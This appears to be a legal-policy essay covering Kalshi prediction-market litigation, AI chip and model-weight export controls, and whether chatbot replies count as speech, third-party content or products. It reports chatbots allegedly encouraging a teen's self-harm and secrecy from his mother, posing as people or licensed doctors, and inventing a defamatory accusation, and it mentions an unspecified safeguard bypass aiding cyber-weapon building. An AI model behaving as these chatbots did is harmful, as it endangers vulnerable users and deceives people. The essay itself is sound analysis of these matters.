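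Kalshi's lawyer William Havemann argues that the CFTC's final rule makes the Ninth Circuit's ruling moot (Sieroty, 2026, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*). His claim seems too strong. Once the rule takes effect, it should weaken the part of the ruling based on the 2011 regulation, and Judge Lee's doubt about what Congress meant by "may" will then matter more. But the court also held that the contracts are probably not swaps, giving no weight to the CFTC's view of the law, and a rule about which contracts an exchange may list does not settle whether they are swaps.

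### Utah and the Supreme Court

In late October 2026 the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies, according to *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026). The co-founders now face criminal trials over conduct that the CFTC says no state may punish. Utah allows no gambling, so Kalshi could not have avoided the charges by getting a state licence.

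New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. Ohio leads 39 states and the District of Columbia in supporting the request (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). The National Football League has joined them, as has the Cabazon Band, a Californian tribe whose 1987 victory in the same Court opened the way for modern tribal casinos. Two associations of gambling regulators make the simplest argument for review, which is that New Jersey cannot apply its gambling law to a Kalshi contract while other states can apply theirs to an identical one (Tupikova, 2026, *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court*).

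Kalshi has hired Paul Clement, who often argues before the Supreme Court, for a possible case there (Law360's *Kalshi Taps Clement For High Court Sports Contracts Fight*). On 9 November, Vladeck, who writes a newsletter about the Court, counted three pending petitions in two of the three appeals and thought the justices might take up the question this term. If they do, the CFTC's new rules may complicate the case, because the appeals courts ruled before the agency adopted them.

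### Who is misclassifying what

Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet* (2026) describes both sides' positions. Companies and the CFTC say the states are mistaking a financial market for a bookmaker. On an exchange, customers trade with one another at prices they set themselves, and can sell before the game ends. Grain futures were also called gambling, and the Supreme Court sided with the Chicago exchange in 1905.

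The states say that Kalshi is a sportsbook posing as an exchange. They can point to its advertising, to products nearly identical to a bookmaker's, and to what it told a court in 2024. They also ask who uses the contracts to hedge. A shop that has ordered 5,000 championship shirts might want to insure against the team losing, but nobody has suggested that such buyers make up much of the trade.

I think the states have the better case, though more because of the law's purpose than its wording. Even Judge Roth found that the contracts seemed to fit the definition of a swap. But that definition comes from a statute meant to make finance safer after the 2008 crisis, which also lists gaming among the subjects on which the CFTC may ban contracts. The list also makes it hard to call the law's coverage of these contracts an accident, because it shows that Congress foresaw event contracts on games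 in 2010. Congress does not seem to have expected the CFTC to defend them in court.

The swap label had a large effect on the business. Sports contracts went from none of Kalshi's trades to more than 90% of them in one year, while Congress changed nothing. Demand for sports betting already existed, and licensed bookmakers were taking billions of dollars in bets. The label gave companies a chance to sell without state licences, including in states where no bookmaker could lawfully operate. At least one company did without that advantage. New Jersey's lawyer told the Third Circuit that Sporttrade sells event contracts in the state and complies with both state and federal rules.

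## Export controls on AI chips and model weights, 2022 to 2026

Kalshi sought a federal category because it wanted a single regulator, but chip makers and AI developers did not ask for theirs. The Commerce Department already kept the export control list that had covered commercial encryption since 1996, and officials could add AI chips and model weights to it without a vote in Congress.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each entry describes a type of equipment, software or "technology", which here means the information needed to make or use a listed item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the use.

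Lawmakers designed export controls for goods that cross borders, but officials had stretched them well before AI. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats that as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under American rules because American technology or machines helped to make it. BIS can also tell a single company in a private "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence.

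### Chips, and what BIS measures

Chips suit export law well because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and engineers can measure their speed. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending China AI chips that passed two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for how quickly they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips, much as software companies had earlier exported versions of their products with weaker, 40-bit encryption.

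In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. The main measure since then has been total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip does each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 threshold was 4,800, with a lower one for chips that do a lot of computing for their size.

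In January 2026 the government loosened the rule for China. Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for chips like the H200, but under the notice in the Federal Register (2026) they decide case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory is not too fast. The exporter has to show that:

- China and Macau will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have bought
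- the sales will not delay American orders
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely

The change applied only to buyers located in China or Macau. A Chinese company could therefore get H200s more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, because US officials still presumed they should refuse its licence application for Singapore.

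### The weights rule of January 2025

A week before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule limited chip exports to most of the world and, for the first time, put model weights on the control list, as entry 4E091. BIS reasoned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance (reproduced in FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

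As WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains, the entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the test, but expected some to do so soon. It left out three groups:

- models whose weights somebody had published
- closed models built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training, whichever was higher
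- closed models that had taken less computing to train than the most powerful published one

Because of the last exclusion, the real threshold would have risen with every large open release. If a company kept secret a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a rival then published one trained with 4 × 10²⁶, the secret model would have come off the list.

For models that stayed on the list, an exporter needed a licence for every country, and officials would presume refusal outside a short list of allies. The rule also claimed control of weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on American chips. A company with a listed model would have faced these results:

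| What the company does | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a Brazilian company | Needs a licence, which officials would presume to refuse |
| Lets a foreign employee in California open the file | Deemed export, but permanent staff of companies based in allied countries needed no licence |
| Answers a question that someone types in Brazil | Allowed |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Exempt |

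The release in the table's last row gives away the most, but it is unrestricted. The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), provides that nothing in its security terms should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". This partly followed existing export law, which has long exempted published information. It also matched the administration's policy. In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications, had recommended monitoring open models for signs of danger and collecting evidence so that the government could act later if the risks grew.

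Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The new administration argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", and American companies and allied governments had also protested. The limits on chips affected far more of these companies and governments than the entry on weights did, and BIS probably dropped that entry because it was part of the same document. BIS did not formally remove the entry until November 2026.

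### How well weights fit the category

In some ways a weights file is an ordinary subject for export control, because it is a definite thing, it is expensive to make, and whoever has it has the model. BIS classed weights under 4E091, where "E" denotes technology, which puts them with blueprints rather than software. Emailing weights abroad would be an export for the same reason that emailing a blueprint is.

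The first difficulty is that model weights can be copied. When the government licenses 1,000 chips, it has 1,000 objects to track, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and one leaked copy can be used to make any number of others. The 2025 rule therefore regulated computer security as well as cross-border transfers. Approved data centres had to limit how fast data could leave any system with access to the weights. If someone could extract the whole file within six months, the data centre had to restrict access to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home connection.

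The second difficulty is that most people use closed models over the internet, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. The problem became urgent on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone.

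*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) gives two accounts of what led to the dispute. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that were also present in other companies' models.

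The legal basis was doubtful on either account. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A chatbot user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code.

The government's best argument concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If this extracts the technology, giving access to the model might count as releasing it. The essay answers that people can also work out source code from object code, with effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that some answers are themselves "technology" if they contain information needed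 to develop something on the control list, such as cyberattack tools. That could justify controlling those answers, but hardly every conversation a foreigner has with the model.

The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, a week after a company called Legion Legaltech sued. The department wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

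In this case the label plainly affected the outcome. The government objected to a weakness in the model's safeguards, which an American could exploit as easily as anyone else. But export law sorts people by nationality, so officials could use it to order the company to exclude foreigners, but not simply to repair the model. The result was both too broad and badly aimed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without wider safety rules for AI, the department may have had no other legal tool.

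### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. On 19 November BIS issued a rule on its own, which it described as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

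According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to export or transfer the chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. News reports, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), have summarised the rule less exactly as treating remote access as an export. The controlled item is still a chip that somebody ships, so BIS avoided the question that had made the June order so doubtful.

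"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200, so that job would have been nearly three times the limit. The rule adds up chips across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. It also covers chips whose use changes after they are sold. Operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

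The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion to China is high, though it excludes many sales to American-owned companies in those countries. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the rule could still change.

No entry on the list covers weights as such. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release, which reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* takes this as a possible sign that officials want more American open models. But Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering including open-weight models in the scheme. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that advanced in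 Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

Controlling open models would require removing the exemption for published information, which would raise First Amendment objections. The argument for protection starts from *Bernstein*, where two judges held that cryptographers used source code to express ideas. Machine-learning researchers likewise publish weights so that others can test their claims and build on their work. The Harvard Law Review essay connects the exemption itself to the constitutional value of free access to information.

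The counterargument is that weights make a model work but communicate very little to a reader. A programmer can follow ten lines of C, but nobody learns anything from reading a trillion numbers. Researchers who study weights run the model or examine it with other software. Weights are closer to the object code in *Corley*, and even harder to read. Under the five-factor test that the Third Circuit adopted in 2026 for gun-printing files, a developer would have to show what the file communicates, and to whom. The research paper that accompanies a model would pass easily, but nobody proposes requiring a license for the paper.

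Both points have merit, and Vagle (2026) considers the question open in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. He still concludes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. Going by *Bernstein*, those would be specific grounds for refusal, a short deadline and prompt court review. The June letter to Anthropic had none of these, and the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the statute under which courts usually review agencies. If judges decide that publishing weights is speech, even weakly protected speech, a system of private letters would probably fail for the same reasons as the encryption rules. A narrow ban on publishing models that can do specific, serious harm would be more likely to survive, since *Corley* upheld a ban aimed at what a program did.

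### Have the controls slowed China?

There is some direct evidence that the chip rules hurt Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to pass the 2022 test, so leaving that loophole open for a year probably weakened the controls.

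The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would be about a million chips of the 2023 generation, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling. The estimate is only a rough guide because smuggling is hard to count and the figure reached the public through a news summary.

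The most common evidence about the controls' effect comes from comparing finished models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model, Kimi K2.7-Code, in the week of the June order, and that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 days later. It describes both as comparable to the American models of the time, but says this does not prove they match Mythos. Such close competition suggests that nearly four years of controls have achieved little.

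That is weak evidence of failure, though, because nobody knows how far behind the Chinese companies would have been without the controls. American companies may also have stronger models than the ones they sell, which would make the true gap larger than it looks. If Chinese developers have distilled American models, as Anthropic has complained, their scores also partly reflect American computing power, which chip controls cannot block.

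The costs to American sellers are also hard to measure. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, but some of the delayed contracts may still go ahead.

### The comparison with encryption

Opponents of AI export controls often compare them to the encryption controls of the 1990s. In both cases, the technology had civilian and military uses, foreign competitors were ready to take the sales, and American companies made weaker versions for export. The encryption controls were relaxed partly because open-source programmers abroad could get around them.

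That comparison works well for model weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export rules have to apply earlier, at the right chokepoints. An article in Transformer makes a related objection to the June order, that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for an earlier version of Mythos. The article accepts that a control can gain time, as intelligence officials hoped the encryption rules would.

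The comparison with encryption fits chips much less well. In the 1990s, anyone with a computer could write a strong cipher, and MIT Press could print one in a book. Modern AI chips come from a handful of factories that took decades and tens of billions of dollars to build. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, so a shortage affects even a country with excellent programmers. Weakened chips also do less damage in the United States than Netscape's weakened browser did. American companies had no reason to buy an H800, and slower chips in China do not make American websites easier to break into.

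Strong encryption mainly protected the people who used it, and the government objected that it could no longer read their messages. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can help someone attack people who have never used it, which is a better reason for keeping it from some users. Defenders can also use the model to find those flaws, and the June order took it away from them as well.

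## What a chatbot says: speech, third-party content or product, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department's June order treated a foreigner's access to a chatbot as an export. People who sue over a chatbot usually complain about what it told them. Under older categories of American law, those words may be third-party content, protected speech, or the output of a defective product.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot over several months that he wants to hurt himself. Its replies encourage him and advise him to keep this from his mother. He harms himself, and she sues the company that runs the chatbot. Her prospects depend heavily on the category:

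| If the replies count as | The rule that follows | What the mother must show |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else's content | Section 230 bars the claim | The company created or developed the replies, at least in part |
| Protected speech | The First Amendment may bar damages | The replies are not speech, or belong to a kind the law may punish |
| Output of a product | The maker answers for defects | A defect caused the injury |

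A judge can apply Section 230 or the First Amendment before the company has handed over any internal documents, so either defence can end the case within months. A product liability claim moves the mother's case towards a jury, and under strict liability she does not have to prove that the company was careless. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, adds that courts have awarded punitive damages against sellers who knew of a danger and gave no warning.

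### Whether the words came from somebody else

Section 230 does not protect a company for content that it created or developed, even "in part". The boy wrote his own messages, but the company's model generated the replies, so the company is not protected just because his messages shaped them. Goldman reports that a judge used the same phrase against LiveRamp, a data company, over files on individuals that it had helped to create.

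The two authors of Section 230, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, agree that it doesn't cover chatbots. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 is Not Fit for AI* reports that in 2023 they opposed extending the immunity to chatbots. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* recalls that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez*. These statements don't bind courts. Judges give little weight to what a statute's authors say 27 years later, and *Gonzalez* was about YouTube's recommendations.

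A language model learns patterns from text that other people wrote, so the company's best reply is that the model only recombines their words. The statute's definitions offer some support for this argument, because they mention software that can "digest" content, and a summary of a web page is a digest.

Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that human writers also rearrange words they have met elsewhere, and this does not excuse them from libel. She adds that immunity would leave some victims with nobody to sue, since no human wrote the false statement. Her example is Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google over an AI-written search summary. Customers allegedly read in the summary that the state's attorney general had sued the firm, and the company says the pages Google cited contained no such claim.

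The recombination argument is stronger when the software quotes a real page accurately. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, told Nolan (2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*) that immunity often survives when AI pulls quotations or snippets, as a search engine does, but that chatbots generate new text for each user. The argument is also stronger when a user works hard to defeat the safeguards, which the boy in the example did not do. The law professor Jess Miers told Reason that liability is hard to justify in that case, and Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators".

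Baughman found in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generated text. This is weaker evidence against the defence than it seems, because companies have not always raised it. Neither Character Technologies, the defendant in the best-known chatbot case, nor OpenAI, in its first libel suit, did so. Pete Furlong, who worked on the case against Character Technologies, told Nolan that this amounted to recognising that the defence was probably invalid. He has an interest in saying so, but a company with a good Section 230 defence would normally use it.

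### Advertisements that Meta helped to write

The closest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Scammers used Facebook and Instagram to draw people into investment groups, where they promoted a Chinese penny stock and then sold their own shares once the price had risen. Victims sued Meta. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes one advertisement that seemed to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary promoting such a group. The victims alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text, images and video around an advertiser's message.

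In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the false promises without the scammers' prompting, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta". The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a nearly identical suit in which the victims complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements. He thought Section 230 clearly covered that.

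The victims' victory in *Bouck* lasted eleven weeks. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, describes how Meta used the March ruling to its advantage. Meta argued that if it had helped to make false statements that led people to buy shares, the suit was a securities case, and a 1998 federal law bars such suits under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case in June. Another judge did the same with two similar suits in July. The allegation that Meta made part of the false statement had got the victims past Section 230, but it also brought their claims under the 1998 law.

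Other judges can still adopt Seeborg's reasoning on Section 230. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts it with *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which the same court ruled in 2024 that a service keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. The distinction between software that sorts other people's words and software that writes its own is workable, but it will be harder to apply to a one-line AI summary of a hundred customer reviews.

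### Whether the words are speech

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots modelled on *Game of Thrones* characters, and his mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted and withdrew from his family. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after last messaging one of the chatbots. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and later rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal.

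The company argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that the company could cite many rulings that threw out claims over songs, films and games said to have led a young person to suicide or murder. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne records.

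Judge Anne Conway ruled on these arguments on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, citing a case in which a beer seller had defended the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. She cited a 1983 decision about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear him talk, for the point that the chatbot had no rights of its own.

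She then wrote that "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that a court must ask how a chatbot resembles a game, not only whether it does, and that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in the 2024 *Moody* case about whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they leave decisions about posts to an AI tool.

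Barrett's question fits the case badly because it concerned a platform's right to exclude posts, whereas Conway had just held that the relevant right belonged to the users. A reader's interest in a text need not depend on its author's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad, though the foreign publishers could hardly have claimed constitutional rights. FIRE, a free-speech group that sought to support an appeal, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

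Supporters have overstated the ruling too. Tech Justice Law, which brings many of these suits, says the First Amendment does not protect the outputs because no human meant to express anything through them. Conway did not decide that, and she agreed with the company that the intent test applies to conduct such as burning a flag.

Calling the chatbot's replies to the boy speech might not save the company. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend, by text message and telephone, to kill himself. A song is released to the public, but Carter, like the chatbot in the example, was answering one vulnerable person whose state of mind she knew. A company would reply that Carter meant what she wrote and that a chatbot has no such intent. That is a fair point against a criminal charge, but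 it is less persuasive in a civil negligence suit, which does not require intent.

### Mushrooms and flight charts

The older rule on books as products comes mainly from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision. Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and they sued its American publisher. The court treated the book's paper and binding as a product, but not the ideas in it. It feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing ideas and theories. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate.

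The mushroom hunters had pointed to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. The judges accepted those cases but compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use without thinking about its author's ideas. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its designers intended.

One of the chart cases illustrates the exception better than the compass does. A passenger plane crashed near Las Vegas in 1964, killing everyone on board, and the airline's insurer blamed the approach chart. The chart's words and figures were correct, but it showed the approach in two views drawn to different scales, and a pilot could easily assume the scales were the same. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the chart was defective because of how it presented accurate information.

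Conway drew the same distinction in *Garcia*. She noted that courts generally do not class ideas, words or images as products, and cited rulings on *Dungeons & Dragons* and the video game *Mortal Kombat*. She also cited a Florida judge's ruling that the Lyft app was a product in a case alleging that its design had distracted a driver. She concluded that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

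The difficulty is that a chatbot's design mostly shows itself in words. The following defects come from Garcia's complaint, except the third, which comes from a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University:

| Alleged defect | Can the company fix it without changing what the chatbot says? |
|---|---|
| No check on users' ages | Yes |
| No way to report a harmful conversation | Yes |
| No alert to a human reviewer when a user seems dangerous | Yes |
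| No setting to exclude indecent replies | Only by blocking some replies |
| Imitation of human habits, such as saying "Uhm" or claiming to be a real person | No |

The first three resemble Snapchat's speed filter. The last is closer to the Las Vegas chart, because a chatbot that poses as a person may lead a child to trust whatever it says. A claim that the chatbot should have answered a suicidal boy differently is about its words, so it should fail as a product claim under Conway's test. But she also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", and that reasoning could allow product claims over almost any reply.

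Classifying a chatbot as a product also extends liability to its suppliers. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because Google had allegedly contributed technology and computing power to the app.

The case ended without a trial. On 7 January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on terms they largely kept private. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and left 90 days to finalise the deal. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' suits.

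### Raine and the cases in San Francisco

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines also argue ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. California courts accept that as one test of a design defect, and the other weighs a design's risks against its benefits.

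OpenAI disputed the cause of death in the answer it filed in November 2025. The company said ChatGPT had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI can raise this defence whichever legal category applies, because the parents have to prove causation under all of them.

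National Law Review reports that in February 2026 a California court brought twelve such cases together in San Francisco, where one judge now handles the steps before trial. More have followed, including three that Tech Justice Law filed in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in these proceedings, since product liability does not cover services. A National Law Review article calls that framing "dispositive" if a court accepts it. It would decide the strict liability claims, but the Raines also allege negligence, which does not require a product. In *Garcia*, Conway allowed the negligence claim on the simpler ground that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm owes a duty of care. Treating a chatbot as a product therefore makes the families' cases easier to prove and more expensive for the companies to lose, but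 the cases could continue without it.

Google told a federal court in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the Florida State University shooting case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The widow suing OpenAI has responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company either.

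### A false accusation in Georgia

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. It invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host unconnected to the case, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company argued, among other things, that ChatGPT was a "private drafting tool" that helped users write content they owned. Judge Tracie Cason let the case go ahead in January 2024. Brown and Hummel (2024) warned companies in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* that such errors might make them liable.

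In May 2025 Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the reply as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he had soon established that the story was false. She also found that Walters had suffered no damage and could not show that OpenAI was at fault. Walters had argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system known to invent things. Cason thought that this argument would make the company liable however much care it took.

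Defamation requires proof of fault and strict product liability does not, so a claim over the same invented statement could succeed or fail depending on which category a court applies. This is a good reason for courts to keep claims about reputation out of product law.

### A state suit over medical licences

Law360 reports that Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence, because some of its chatbots allegedly told users they were licensed practitioners and gave licence numbers.

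The state does not need to show that a chatbot is a product, though the company could still argue that the chatbot's words are protected speech. A law against impostors fits the allegation well, but it would fit less well against a chatbot that gives health information without claiming to be a doctor.

### Which label is ahead

The product label is ahead at the earliest stage of litigation, the motion to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. *Garcia* never got beyond it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) similarly reports that judges have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity to AI tools, "at least at the motion to dismiss stage".

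There seems to be no jury verdict yet over a chatbot's replies, and no appeals court ruling on which legal category they belong in. Crowell & Moring's August survey cites only trial judges on generated text. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in *Garcia* in July 2025, and the settlement then ended the defendants' chance to appeal later. Companies have reason to settle the cases most likely to set a damaging precedent, so appeals courts may hear weaker cases first. They may also address the question through social media, if the appeal of the Los Angeles verdict on Instagram and YouTube decides how far a design claim can reach into content.

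Members of Congress have proposed to settle the legal category by statute. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have removed the immunity from claims involving generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. The bill covered any conduct that "involves the use" of generative AI by a service, so a message board that used AI to translate its members' posts might have lost protection for what the members wrote. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would instead apply product liability to AI systems, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* notes. That would end the argument over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but a company could still claim that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output.

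### Europe names software as a product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 defines software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. It replaces a 1985 directive that covered "movables" and left it unclear whether that included software. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products put on the market after that date. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied as part of a business.

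The directive would help the mother in the example. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A judge can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the model learned the fault after release if the model was still under the company's control.

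But Europe has kept the rule from the mushroom case. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the faulty advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the new directive keeps that position: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product".

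European judges will therefore have to separate a chatbot's design from its words, as Conway had to, but the status of software is already decided for them. They may be more willing to hold companies responsible for the words. Marcus writes in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* that a German court has held companies liable for their chatbots' errors.

Chatbots already on the market in early December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules at first. But a substantially modified product counts as new under the directive, and according to its preamble, a software update or an AI system's continued learning can be such a modification. Because developers replace the models behind their chatbots every few months, most chatbots Europeans use will probably come under the new rules within about a year.

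## Older laws that reach AI because of their wording

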